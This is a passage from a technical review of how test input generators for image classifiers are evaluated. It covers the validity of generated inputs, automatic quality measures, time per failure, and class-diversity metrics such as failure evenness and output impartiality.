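DeepWalk's lead over the runner-up grew from 13% to more than 100%. The tools stayed in the same order, but someone who read only the first column would have thought the top three were about equally good.

The second column may be somewhat unfair to the older tools. Yuan and colleagues point out that clipping each pixel value to the range from 0 to 255 easily fixes the problem for images. They removed the images instead, though some might still have fooled the network after clipping. Common image libraries clip values automatically when they save an image, so an image opened from disk may differ from the one on which the network failed.

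A picture can pass the format check and still show nothing, like the black images that gave SinVAD its perfect failure rates on ImageNet. A black image has legal pixel values, and the network assigns it one of 1,000 labels, which will seldom be the seed's. A tool that produced only black images would therefore score close to 100% both per seed and per input. Mzoughi and colleagues also report an infinite average size for SinVAD's alterations on ImageNet. Pixel values within the legal range cannot produce an infinite average, so some of the pictures probably broke the format as well.

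### What people see in the pictures

Riccio and Tonella had people judge the output of five tools. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels, and SinVAD and Feature Perturbations use generative models. DeepJanus turns a digit into a set of curves, bends the curves and draws the digit again. The researchers used MNIST, ImageNet and SVHN, a collection of colour photographs of house numbers. Each tool supplied 100 misclassified pictures for MNIST, 100 for SVHN and 20 for ImageNet, except DeepJanus, which cannot describe a photograph as curves. To limit the cost, every digit started as a 5 and every ImageNet picture as a pizza.

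The researchers recruited 220 people through a crowdsourcing site. Two people saw each picture and either chose a class or said the picture did not belong to the domain. The researchers discarded pictures if the two disagreed about validity. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of the remaining pictures that people judged valid, and the second is the share of those valid pictures that kept their label.

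| Tool | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| SinVAD | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | not run |

On the two digit datasets, most pictures were valid, but many had changed class. SinVAD's SVHN pictures looked like real house numbers, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed a 5, so the network may well have classified the rest correctly. Judged only on whether its pictures were recognisable, SinVAD would have ranked second on SVHN.

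DLFuzz has the highest validity on all three collections, partly because it changes the pictures so little. Riccio and Tonella note that such faint, carefully chosen noise rarely occurs outside a deliberate attack, so these pictures are more useful for security testing than for predicting how a network will perform in ordinary use. DeepXplore makes stronger changes, and its lighting effect turned some pictures almost completely white or black.

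Discarding the disputed pictures makes the tools look better than they are. On SVHN, the two people disagreed about roughly a quarter to a third of each tool's pictures. DeepXplore's 77% is 52 valid pictures out of the 68 on which they agreed. If a valid picture is one that people can label confidently, the other 32 are arguably invalid, and the share falls to 52%. By that definition, about six of SinVAD's 100 SVHN failures are true ones. The ImageNet figures are even less certain, because SinVAD's 60% comes from only ten pictures.

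Researchers also disagree about whether a valid picture has to look real. Riccio and Tonella say it doesn't, because a heavily edited photograph of a dog may look unreal and still be recognisable as an animal. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) says cartoon-like pictures are arguably not valid tests even when people can recognise the object. It therefore asks people to rate realism from 0 to 1 and, separately, to judge whether the label is preserved. It also reports how often they could not decide on the label.

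Non-experts cannot always judge whether a picture is valid. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, worked with a company that looks for defects in power equipment. The company had photographs from South Korea and used a generative model to add Canadian snow, rain and fog. Two trained labellers could reject pictures that were distorted or had lost part of the equipment, but they could not tell whether a cracked insulator was still cracked in the snow, so the company's experts had to check that. Only 54% of the 6,493 altered pictures were valid.

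### Which generative model keeps the label

The tools in Riccio and Tonella's study differ in how they make pictures and how they search, so the study cannot separate the two effects. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* uses the same search method with three kinds of generative model: a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture by removing the noise step by step. Each model produced 100 starting pictures per task, and the search used those that the classifier labelled correctly. It altered the latent vector behind each picture until the classifier's label changed or 250 rounds had passed. A total of 364 people judged the results, again two per picture.

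The table gives the results for the larger of two step sizes. The three numbers in each cell count the failing pictures, the ones that people judged valid, and the valid ones that also kept their label.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99, 73, 36 | 96, 67, 42 | 87, 35, 12 |
| SVHN | 66, 26, 8 | 83, 30, 15 | 95, 22, 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39, 12, 4 | 69, 22, 5 | 87, 54, 37 |
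| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14, 14, 9 | 85, 71, 23 | 87, 82, 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25, 20, 15 | 99, 86, 44 | 73, 73, 63 |

Of the 1,104 failing pictures in the table, 363 are valid and keep their label, so about two thirds are not true failures. On SVHN, the diffusion model found the most failures but the fewest true ones. For pizza, the GAN found 26 more failures than the diffusion model but 19 fewer true ones. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the table supports the benchmark's conclusion that diffusion models are best for complex pictures. However, the benchmark's claim that the diffusion model preserved up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN on CIFAR-10 seems to be a mistake, because the counts are 37 and 5, which differ by 32 but have a ratio of about seven.

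The validity shares look worse than Riccio and Tonella's partly because the benchmark divides by all failing pictures, so a picture on which the two people disagreed lowers the model's share.

The benchmark showed no clear evidence that larger steps reduce validity or label preservation, but the effect depended heavily on the task. On MNIST, larger steps raised the GAN's true failures from 5 to 42. On SVHN, they raised the diffusion model's failures from 66 to 95 but cut its true failures from 15 to 4, so a tester who chose the step size by counting all failures would have picked the worse setting.

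Tools can generate more valid inputs by limiting how far they move from typical pictures. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), people judged whether MNIST test pictures were valid examples of their class, which covers both domain and label. They accepted 44% of the pictures generated without such a limit and 80% of those generated with a moderate one. The 44% is 11 out of 25 pictures, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

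### Automatic measures

Human judgement is slow and costs money, so many studies use a computed score instead. Two of the most common scores use Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet.

The Inception Score uses the probabilities that this classifier gives to each class:

Inception Score = exp(average over the pictures of KL(class probabilities for the picture ‖ average class probabilities for the whole set)).

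KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The score is high when Inception gives each picture a high probability of belonging to one class and the pictures cover many classes. If it gives ten pictures ten different labels, each with probability 1, the score is 10. If it gives them all the same label, the score is 1. The formula does not use the seeds' labels, so a 4 that has become a clear 9 does not lower the score.

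The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares generated pictures with real ones. Inception turns every picture into a list of numbers, called features, and the FID compares the means and the spread of these features in the two sets. With a single feature, the formula would be

FID = (difference between the means)² + (difference between the standard deviations)².

The full version does the same for many features at once and includes the correlations between them. A lower FID is better. But if a tool turned every 4 into a 9 and every 9 into a 4, the set of pictures could stay the same and the FID could be zero, although every changed picture would have the wrong label. Dola (2023) adds in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* that the FID is biased, depends on the number of pictures and varies with the software that computes it.

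Yuan and colleagues calculated both scores for altered ImageNet pictures. DeepWalk had an Inception Score of 34 and an FID of 54, while the other four tools had Inception Scores from 10 to 23 and FIDs from 67 to 120. They conclude that DeepWalk's pictures are more recognisable and presumably keep their labels. The scores support the claim that DeepWalk's pictures look more like real photographs, but they are weak evidence that the labels still apply. Each score also describes a whole set of pictures, so neither can show which failing inputs to remove from the count.

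Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) compares an altered picture with its seed by passing both through a trained network and adding up the weighted differences between their features at several layers. A low value means that the pictures look alike. In the study by Mzoughi and colleagues, SinVAD's ImageNet pictures averaged 0.94, compared with 0.22 to 0.44 for the other tools, so LPIPS did expose the worst case. But it measures distance from the seed, not validity. If a standing dog is altered to lie down, the new picture may be far from its seed and still show a dog, while a change as small as one short stroke can turn a 4 into a 9.

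Mzoughi and colleagues observed that tools with higher failure rates tended to make less natural images, as measured by LPIPS. This pattern holds fairly well on ImageNet but not on MNIST, where AdvGAN had both the highest failure rate and the lowest LPIPS.

Many tools use a simpler rule and limit how much the pixels may change. Yuan and colleagues use a handwritten 1 to show how this rule can fail. Erasing most of the stroke changes fewer pixels than rotating and resizing the digit, but only the rotated version is still a 1. Vekariya and colleagues object that strict limits can exclude conditions a driving system will meet, because fog, blur and changes in lighting affect the whole picture. They apply these effects without a strict limit and count every misclassified result as a failure, so it is unclear how many of the pictures a person could still read.

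### Validators that learn from the training data

Distribution-based validators try to tell whether a generated picture resembles the training data. They use a VAE trained on that data to compress and rebuild each picture, and reject the pictures it rebuilds badly. Riccio and Tonella compared two of these validators with human judgements.

DAIV, from *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021), needs a second collection of pictures that are certainly invalid, such as pictures of clothes for a digit classifier. It picks the cut-off that best separates the two collections. SelfOracle needs only the training data. It estimates the distribution of reconstruction errors on that data and sets the cut-off to reject a chosen share of normal pictures, 0.01% in this study.

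The two validators agreed with people 78% of the time on average, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match.

| | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIV agrees with people | 67% | 70% | 87% |
| SelfOracle agrees with people | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| Share that people judged valid | 96% | 81% | 87% |

The validators' agreement with people looks much weaker next to the last row, which is calculated from the study's counts. People judged most of the pictures valid, so a rule that accepted every picture would have agreed with them about 88% of the time, more often than either validator did. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every picture, including the SinVAD pictures that people rejected. ImageNet is so varied that a VAE trained on it can rebuild almost anything.

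On MNIST, the validators were too strict about harmless changes. Every training picture has a black background, so slight background noise, which people hardly notice, is enough to make a digit unlike the VAE's training data. DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 DeepXplore digits that people accepted, and accepted all 18 that people rejected.

Dola used the DAIV method to estimate that, on average, 42% of the inputs from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and a third tool, DeepConcolic, were invalid. That estimate is probably too high, at least for MNIST, because the method rejects so many good digits. In Dola's check, the validator separated digits from clothes almost perfectly, but that is easier than separating a slightly noisy digit from a ruined one. The method can also accept invalid inputs. Dola notes that a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 may rate house numbers as more typical than CIFAR-10 pictures. Neither validator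 checks the label, so the generative-model benchmark relied on people instead.

The most promising approach combines several measures with some human judgement. Ghobari and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict validity from 13 image-comparison measures, including a VAE's reconstruction error, and asked a person to label the images it could not classify confidently. With the same amount of human labelling, this approach was on average at least 12.9% more accurate than two methods that each use a single measure.

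People still had to label 43% of the power-equipment pictures and 82% of a set of altered CIFAR-10 pictures to reach 99% accuracy. That figure includes the pictures that people labelled, so the software got about one in 18 wrong of the remaining 18% of CIFAR-10 pictures, which it decided itself. When the software accepts an invalid picture, engineers investigate a misleading failure, and when it rejects a valid one, they lose a good test.

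### Whether invalid inputs should count at all

The generative-model benchmark argues that invalid inputs may not be worth analysing, because such pictures cannot occur in the real world and reveal little about the network's defects. Dola adds that developers who spend time on meaningless failures may stop using the tool. Invalid inputs also take testing time away from inputs the network will receive in use.

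However, a network in use can receive invalid inputs, for example when a camera breaks or someone covers the lens. Ordinary programs often check for such inputs. Riccio and Tonella give the example of a square-root function, which should report an error when given a negative number. A classifier of animal pictures has no such check and will name an animal even when given a picture of a car. If a wrong answer could cause harm, engineers need to know that the system acts on a black picture as if it showed something.

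Labelling a black picture as a digit is a different defect from misreading a legible 4. More training on labelled digits would not fix it, because a black picture has no correct digit label. The system needs a way to reject such inputs. One black picture is enough to show that it lacks one, and a thousand more would only raise the failure count. Studies should therefore report invalid inputs separately, with rejection as the expected answer, and leave them out of the count used to rank tools by the mistakes they find. Pictures altered by faint noise are valid because people can still read them, but how much the resulting failures matter depends on whether the network will face deliberate attacks.

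## The time it takes to find a failure

A count of valid failures does not measure how long the tool took to find them. Four measures of time are in use. In the table, T is the total running time, and G and F are again the numbers of generated and failing inputs. Each invented tool ran for one hour (3,600 seconds).

| Measure | Formula | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per generated input | T / G | 0.36 s | 3.6 s |
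| Time per failure | T / F | 1.8 s | 12 s |
| Time per valid failure | T / valid failing inputs | 7.2 s | 13.3 s |
| Time to first failure | time from the start to the first failing input | about 137 s | about 30 s |

Time per failure combines the tool's speed with its failure rate. Dividing both T and F by G gives

time per failure = (T / G) / (F / G) = 1 / (failure rate per input × inputs per second).

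Tool A generates 2.78 inputs per second and 20% of them fail, so it finds one failure every 1.8 seconds. Tool B generates 0.278 inputs per second and 30% of them fail, so it finds one every 12 seconds. Even if all of Tool B's inputs failed, it would take 3.6 seconds per failure, twice as long as Tool A.

Tool A takes 180 seconds per defeated seed and Tool B takes 60, which reverses their order by time per failure. With its two hours of training included, Tool B takes 36 seconds per failure and 40 seconds per valid failure.

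### Waiting for the first failure

The last row of the table depends on how the failures are spread over the seeds. Suppose each tool works through its 100 seeds one at a time in random order and spends 36 seconds on each. Only 20 of the seeds yield a failure for Tool A, and on average 3.8 unproductive seeds come before the first of them. Tool A therefore runs for about 137 seconds before its first failure and then finds 100 failures in the next 36 seconds. Tool B has 60 productive seeds, so on average only 0.66 unproductive ones come before the first. It then needs about two attempts to find a failure, for a total of about 30 seconds.

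Time to first failure suits a tester who stops at the first failure, perhaps to repair the network before testing it again. But each run gives only one number, which depends heavily on which seed came first, so a reliable average requires many runs.

Some searches end without finding a failure. In *One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners*, Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested systems in which a neural network recognises symbols and a program reasons about them, for example by reading the digits of a Sudoku and checking them against the rules. They gave each tool 256 queries per seed, where each query runs the system once on a new input. If none of the 256 fails, we know only that the time to first failure is longer than the search. One way to keep such a search in the average is to enter its full duration, but this makes the average too low. If one search finds a failure after 10 minutes and another finds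 none in 60, the recorded average is 35 minutes, although the second search might have needed many hours.

### Fast tools that seldom succeed

Mzoughi and colleagues report the running time per image for each of their four tools, but not the time per failure, which can be estimated by dividing each tool's time per image by its failure rate.

| Tool | MNIST, per image | MNIST, per failure | CIFAR-10, per image | CIFAR-10, per failure | ImageNet, per image | ImageNet, per failure |
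|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 2.15 s | 3.0 or 5.6 s | 46.34 s | 64 or 776 s | 1,080 s | 53 min or 13 h |
| DeepFault | 0.178 s | 17.8 s | 0.974 s | 1.1 s | 743 s | 29 min |
| AdvGAN | 15.6 s | 15.7 s | 25.2 s | 30 s | 60 s | 3 min |
| SinVAD | 57.6 s | 65 s | 87 s | 166 or 108 s | 540 s | unusable pictures |

DeepFault is by far the fastest tool per image on MNIST, but only 1% of its inputs fail. It therefore takes 17.8 seconds per failure, slightly longer than AdvGAN, which takes almost 90 times as long per image. On CIFAR-10, 90% of DeepFault's inputs fail, and it is the fastest tool both per image and per failure.

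Some cells hold two values because Mzoughi and colleagues do not make clear what "per image" means. They ran each tool on ten seeds and divided the total time by the number of "images tested". If those images are the seeds, DeepHunter spent 46.34 seconds on each CIFAR-10 seed and found a failure for 72% of them, or 64 seconds per seed with a failure. If they are the generated pictures, 6% of which failed, DeepHunter took 776 seconds per failing input.

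Results from the DeepWalk study make 776 seconds per failure hard to believe. Yuan and colleagues ran DeepHunter, guided by neuron coverage, for four hours on a VGG16 network for CIFAR-10, the same network design, and it found 1,714 failures. That is one every 8.4 seconds, on an older graphics card. At 776 seconds each, it would have found about 19. The times per image are therefore probably times per seed. If so, DeepHunter's time per failing input is 776 seconds divided by the number of images it generated from each seed, which the paper does not give. On MNIST, DeepHunter has the shortest time in the table under either reading.

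All these estimates combine failure rates from an experiment on 1,000 images with times from a separate experiment on only ten. At a failure rate of 1%, ten DeepFault inputs would usually include no failures.

A tool that takes longer to run can still take less time per failure found. In *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Mimicry took 38.3 seconds to generate and run 10,000 inputs for LeNet-4, while SinVAD took 11.8. Mimicry is slower because it refines each input repeatedly against the network under test. But it found 2,451 failures, while SinVAD found 322. If the counts and times refer to the same inputs, Mimicry took 16 milliseconds per failure and SinVAD took 37. The paper's own tool, LATTE, which alters each seed's code once without further refinement, took 3 milliseconds. The paper's description of its budget could also mean that the counts come from a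 million inputs, in which case all three times per failure are 100 times longer and their order stays the same.

### Who pays for the training

SinVAD's speed differs by a factor of about 50,000 between these two studies. On MNIST with LeNet-5, it took 57.6 seconds per image in the study by Mzoughi and colleagues and about 1.1 milliseconds per input in the LATTE paper. The difference between two modern graphics cards could explain only a small part of this gap.

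Much of the gap probably comes from set-up time, which a tool needs before it can generate its first input. Mzoughi and colleagues attribute SinVAD's long times on the small datasets mainly to training its VAE, and they spread that training time over only ten seeds. If training took up nearly all of the 576 seconds, a run with 1,000 seeds would have taken less than a second per image. The LATTE paper excludes training time, on the grounds that testers train a generative model once and then reuse it.

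AdvGAN's times may include training as well. It alters a picture with a single pass through its generator, which should take a small fraction of a second on MNIST rather than 15.6 seconds. If training accounts for the rest, AdvGAN would become the fastest of the four tools on MNIST once a tester had a few hundred seeds.

The DeepWalk study gives enough detail to work out how much set-up time matters. Yuan and colleagues don't count the time spent training the generative model, which was a day for ImageNet and two hours for CIFAR-10. In six hours of testing the ImageNet version of ResNet-50, with both tools guided by neuron coverage, DeepWalk found 19,679 failures and DeepHunter found 7,455. These counts exclude pictures with impossible pixel values but include pictures that no longer matched their label.

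| Treatment of DeepWalk's training | DeepWalk, time per failure | DeepHunter, time per failure |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 1.1 s | 2.9 s |
| Charged in full to this network | 5.5 s | 2.9 s |
| Shared equally by five networks | 2.0 s | 2.9 s |

Sharing the generative model across networks is reasonable because it depends on the pictures and not on the network under test, and the study used one model for five ImageNet networks. DeepWalk would be the better choice for a tester with three or more networks like this one, and DeepHunter for a tester with one or two. Even with a single network, DeepWalk would overtake DeepHunter about 39 hours after the start of training if both tools kept up their speed.

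Under this guidance, DeepWalk's lead was larger on ResNet-50 than on any other ImageNet network. Across all five networks, DeepWalk found 37,501 failures and DeepHunter found 18,522, with each tool testing for 30 hours in total. Counting the day of training removes almost all of DeepWalk's advantage, because it then needed 5.2 seconds per failure, compared with 5.8 for DeepHunter. With NLC as the guide, both tools found many more failures, and DeepWalk stayed clearly ahead at 0.5 seconds per failure, compared with 1.2 for DeepHunter.

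On CIFAR-10, training takes only two hours and matters less. With neuron coverage as the guide, adding the full two hours to a single network's testing time makes DeepWalk fall behind DeepHunter on only one of the five networks, MobileNet-V2, where DeepWalk needs 27.0 seconds per failure and DeepHunter 22.8. On ResNet-50, DeepWalk's time per failure rises from 3.5 to 5.3 seconds, still below DeepHunter's 7.2. On the study's driving networks, where training took about a day, DeepWalk also stays ahead of DeepRoad, a tool that adds rain or snow to road scenes. DeepWalk found 15,547 failures in six hours, while DeepRoad found 2,375 with its rain setting. DeepWalk needed 6.9 seconds per failure with its training included, and DeepRoad needed 9.1 without any, because Yuan and colleagues used a version that its makers had already trained.

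DeepWalk has another set-up step, which Yuan and colleagues did not time. It has to find the latent vector for every seed by solving a small optimisation problem for each of 100,000 ImageNet pictures. They say only that this takes much less computation than training an encoder to find the vectors, which would have nearly doubled the computation needed for training. Tools without a generative model can need preparation too. One of DeepHunter's coverage measures requires the normal output range of every neuron, which the tool gets by running the network on all the training data.

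### Runs without failures, and averages

TensorFuzz, guided by neuron coverage, found no failures in four hours on the CIFAR-10 version of DenseNet121, so its time per failure, four hours divided by zero, is undefined. But if failures arrive at random at a constant average rate, a tool that averaged one every 80 minutes would have about a 5% chance of finding none in four hours. TensorFuzz's true time per failure on that network is therefore probably longer than 80 minutes.

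Leaving runs that find no failures out of the average time to find a failure makes a tool look faster than it is, because those runs are its worst. Reporting failures per hour avoids this problem, since a run with no failures counts as zero and can be averaged with the rest.

Averages cause trouble even when every run finds something. Suppose that a tool runs twice for one hour and finds 100 failures in one run and a single failure in the other. There are two obvious ways to average:

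- Pooling the runs gives 7,200 / 101 = 71 seconds per failure.
- Averaging the two separate times gives (36 + 3,600) / 2 = 1,818 seconds per failure.

The pooled number measures how long a tester will wait per failure over many runs. The mean of the separate times depends almost entirely on the bad run. Readers need the results of the individual runs to see that the tool is unreliable.

TensorFuzz's results show the same effect. In four hours on each of the five CIFAR-10 networks, it found 40, 12, 8, 0 and 2 failures. Dividing the total time by the total number of failures gives 1,161 seconds per failure. Averaging four of the networks' times per failure gives 2,640 seconds, even though this leaves out the network on which the tool found nothing.

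Published speed ratios can also depend on this choice. Wen and colleagues gave every tool the same number of queries. TensorFuzz, which they adapted for the purpose, produced a failure in 6.06% of them, compared with 16.17% for the best version of their own tool, and took 1.11 times as long. At those rates, TensorFuzz should have found failures at 0.34 times the speed of the other tool, but they report 0.45, perhaps because they averaged differently over their nine combinations of dataset and system. By either figure, TensorFuzz was less than half as fast.

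### When the search slows down

Many tools find the easy failures first and then slow down, which a single time per failure doesn't show. For example, of two more invented tools, X finds 500 failures in the first ten minutes and 0.4 per minute after that, while Y finds ten per minute throughout.

| Length of the test | X: failures, time per failure | Y: failures, time per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 500, 1.2 s | 100, 6 s |
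| 1 hour | 520, 6.9 s | 600, 6 s |
| 2 hours | 544, 13.2 s | 1,200, 6 s |

X finds failures five times as fast in a ten-minute test but less than half as fast in a two-hour test. After the first ten minutes, X takes 150 seconds to find each further failure, but none of its averages show this. A curve of failures against time shows both the early lead and the slowdown. *STELLAR* (2026), which describes a tool for testing applications built on language models, measures failures this way after removing duplicates and invalid inputs such as empty questions.

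Some tools stop early. In the DeepWalk study, for example, DeepTest ran out of seeds before its six hours were up, so dividing the full six hours by its failure count makes it look slower than it was while running. The time it actually ran is the better measure for a tester who needs failures quickly, but stopping early is a weakness for one who wants as many failures as possible in six hours.

### Hardware and model calls

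Times from different papers can be compared only if the experiments ran on comparable machines. Yuan and colleagues used an Nvidia RTX 2080 graphics card, Mzoughi and colleagues used A100s, and the LATTE experiments ran on an RTX 6000 Ada. Times also depend on how well a tool uses the card. LATTE can process many inputs at once because no input depends on the result for another, while SinVAD needs the network's output before it can take the next step.

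Larger networks also slow some tools much more than others. From MNIST to ImageNet, AdvGAN's time per image rose by a factor of four, DeepHunter's by about 500 and DeepFault's by more than 4,000. A speed ranking on a small digit classifier is therefore a poor predictor of speed on a large network.

The number of model calls, meaning how many times the tool runs the network under test, does not depend on the speed of the hardware, so other researchers can reproduce it. This measure is especially useful when the network takes a lot of computation to run or its owner charges for each call. It differs from the number of generated inputs because a tool such as Mimicry may call the network many times to produce one input.

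But a count of model calls leaves out the work that the tool does between them. BayesWarp, the tool in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*, builds a statistical model of how the network responds to alterations. At each step it samples candidate alterations, scores them with this model and applies only the most promising one. Scoring the candidates and repeatedly fitting the statistical model take time but add no calls to the network. According to the paper, the standard version of the method can become too slow as results accumulate, so BayesWarp uses an approximation. White-box tools also take time that a count of calls misses, because computing a gradient or recording every neuron's activity takes longer than reading only the label.

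Wen and colleagues report both units. With the number of queries fixed, choosing inputs at random took 0.71 times as long as their best method because it skipped scoring the inputs, but it found failures at only a fifth of that method's speed. Scoring was worth the time in that study, though it might not have been with a network that runs almost instantly.

Time is a less reliable measure when testing language-model applications, because a tool often calls an outside service whose response time varies. When the service is slow, even a good tool runs fewer tests and finds fewer failures in the same time. *STELLAR* therefore also reports failures as a share of the tests executed.

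Such tests may use two more language models, one to write the questions and another to judge the answers, and both add to the time per failure. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) uses models in both roles and gives each search two hours. Its experiments took more than 48 days of running time. Few researchers can repeat such long experiments often enough to get reliable averages.

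### The time people spend

None of these times includes the work of the person who examines the failures. Guo and colleagues point out that the efficiency of methods that select inputs for labelling depends on the cost of the labels, while the studies they reviewed report running time. The efficiency of generators also depends on human work when somebody has to check which failing inputs are valid.

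If a person checks every failing input, the total cost is

time per valid failure = (machine time per failure + checking time per failure) / share of failing inputs that are valid.

Suppose each check takes ten seconds. Tool A then needs (1.8 + 10) / 0.25 = 47 seconds per valid failure, and Tool B needs (12 + 10) / 0.9 = 24 seconds. Tool A was faster when only machine time counted, but three quarters of the pictures it produces are invalid. Checking all 2,000 takes more than five and a half hours, compared with 50 minutes for Tool B's 300.

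With its two hours of training included, Tool B needs 51 seconds per valid failure, slightly more than Tool A. It becomes faster than Tool A again once a check takes longer than about 11 seconds, which is likely if two people look at every picture, as in the crowdsourced studies of validity. Adding people's time to computing time also counts an hour of a person's work the same as an hour on a graphics card. The person usually costs more, which favours the tool with fewer invalid failures.

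## Diversity by class: covered classes and output impartiality

A tool that finds a valid failure every few seconds may be finding much the same failure each time. The easiest way to check is to look at the wrong labels, which the tool has already recorded. Yuan and colleagues reason that more varied failures are more likely to have different root causes, so they rank tools by how many different wrong labels the failures cover and break ties by how evenly the failures are spread across those labels.

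### Covered classes

The number of covered classes is the number of distinct wrong labels that the network gives to the failing inputs. The network mislabels all of Tool A's failing digits as 8 or 3, so Tool A covers two classes. It gives all ten wrong labels across Tool B's failing digits, so Tool B covers ten.

Some descriptions don't specify whether to count the true labels of the failing inputs or the wrong labels the network gives them. If a network classifies every digit as an 8, its failing inputs have nine different true labels but only one wrong label. If another network misclassifies only 4s, but as each of the other nine digits, its failing inputs have one true label and nine wrong ones. Guo and colleagues describe the share of each class as "the ratio of incorrect predictions of class c", which could refer to either kind of label.

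Yuan and colleagues count the distinct wrong labels that the network returns. They must have counted these, because their ImageNet seeds came from only 100 classes, yet the failures that DeepWalk found on one network covered 849. A tester can also count distinct pairs of true and wrong labels. Ten classes allow 90 such pairs, and each of the two networks in the example above produces only nine, so this count shows that both make few of the possible kinds of error. Failing inputs that are invalid or whose true class has changed can inflate any of these counts.

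### Entropy and evenness

Tool A covers two classes whether its 2,000 failures split equally between the two labels or 1,999 to 1. Shannon entropy, a measure from information theory, takes the split into account. Imagine drawing one failing input at random and learning its wrong label. If a share p of the failures has that label, the surprise is −log p. This is zero when every failure has the same label, and it grows as the label becomes rarer. Entropy is the average surprise:

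H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over the labels. A label that never occurs adds nothing.

With natural logarithms, an 8 has a surprise of 0.105 for Tool A because it makes up 90% of the failures, and a 3 has a surprise of 2.303 because it makes up 10%. The entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325. For Tool B, each label makes up 10% of the failures and has a surprise of 2.303, so the entropy is also 2.303. This equals ln 10, the maximum for ten classes, because entropy is highest when all labels are equally common.

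The peak rises with the number of classes, so the entropy for a network with ten classes is not comparable with the entropy for one with 1,000. Ecologists face the same difficulty when they measure how evenly the animals in a sample fall into species. In 1966 the ecologist Evelyn Pielou proposed dividing the entropy by its maximum, which gives a score from 0 to 1 called Pielou's evenness. Applied to the wrong predictions alone, it becomes

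failure evenness = −Σ p log p / log(number of classes).

Tool A scores 0.325 / 2.303 = 0.14 and Tool B scores 1. The base of the logarithm does not change the scores, because it scales the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

### Output impartiality

Harel-Canada and colleagues brought Pielou's evenness into neural network testing, but they apply it to all of the network's predictions on a test suite, right and wrong. They call the result output impartiality:

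output impartiality = −Σ P log P / log(number of classes),

where P is the share of all inputs in the suite that the network assigns to a class. The idea comes from a principle in ordinary software testing that a suite should make the program produce many different outputs. It describes the test suite, and Harel-Canada and colleagues distinguish it from fairness, which concerns a model's bias over attributes such as gender or race.

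Tool A's 8,000 non-failing inputs give 800 predictions of each digit. Adding the failing inputs brings the 8s to 2,600 and the 3s to 1,000, while the other eight digits stay at 800. The entropy of these shares is 2.197, so the output impartiality is 2.197 / 2.303 = 0.95. Tool B's suite has 100 predictions of each digit and scores 1. The two suites look almost equally varied, although Tool A's failure evenness is only 0.14. Tool A's correct predictions are spread evenly across the digits and outnumber its failures four to one, so the skew in the failures has little effect on the score.

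A suite with equal numbers of each digit gets the maximum score of 1 for output impartiality when the network classifies every input correctly. It also scores 1 when the network gets every input wrong by reading each digit as the next one, with 9 read as 0. Output impartiality therefore cannot show whether a tool has found any failures.

The score is even harder to interpret when the seeds are unbalanced. Riccio and Tonella used only 5s as seeds in their study. A suite containing only 5s that the network classifies correctly has an output impartiality of 0, and the score rises as failures appear. Harel-Canada and colleagues avoid this problem by using the same number of images from each class.

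Failure evenness is better for comparing tools because it ignores correct predictions. It also depends on the seeds, but less. If all the seeds are 5s, no wrong label can be a 5, so failure evenness cannot exceed ln 9 / ln 10 = 0.95.

### Dividing by the wrong number

Papers differ in what they divide the entropy by, and the choice changes the score a good deal.

| Entropy divided by | Tool A | Tool B |
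|---|---|---|
| Log of all classes (ln 10 for both) | 0.14 | 1 |
| Log of the classes observed (ln 2 for A, ln 10 for B) | 0.47 | 1 |
| Number of classes (10 for both) | 0.03 | 0.23 |

Ecologists often use the second version because they don't know how many species they have missed. *Ecology of sand flies*, a study of biting insects in Iran, divides by the log of the number of species in the sample. For testing tools, this version ignores the classes that a tool never reached. If Tool A's failures split equally between the labels 8 and 3, it would score 1, the same as Tool B. The score is also undefined when all failures have the same label, because the log of 1 is zero. QIIME 2, a software package for analysing communities of microbes, marks such samples as undefined and lets the user drop them.

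With natural logarithms, the version in the last row cannot exceed ln 10 / 10 = 0.23 for ten classes or 0.007 for 1,000 classes. In the DeepWalk paper, Yuan and colleagues call this formula "scaled entropy" and incorrectly state that it ranges from 0 to 1. They report values near 0.99 for ten classes, which the formula cannot produce with any usual base of logarithm.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021), by the same three researchers, contains the same formula, but one result suggests that they divided the entropy by the log of the number of classes observed. A search on ImageNet found five failures with four different wrong labels, so two failures must share a label and the other three must each have their own. The entropy is therefore 1.33. Dividing by ln 4 gives 0.96, the value in the paper, while dividing by ln 1,000 would give only 0.19. When a tool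 covers all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the number observed equals the total, so the error in the printed formula probably doesn't affect the DeepWalk results.

Guo and colleagues repeat the faulty formula in their 2025 survey and label it "#CoveredClasses", although it doesn't count classes. They also print output impartiality without its minus sign, as Harel-Canada and colleagues had done. Without the minus sign, scores range from −1 to 0, because the log of a share is never positive.

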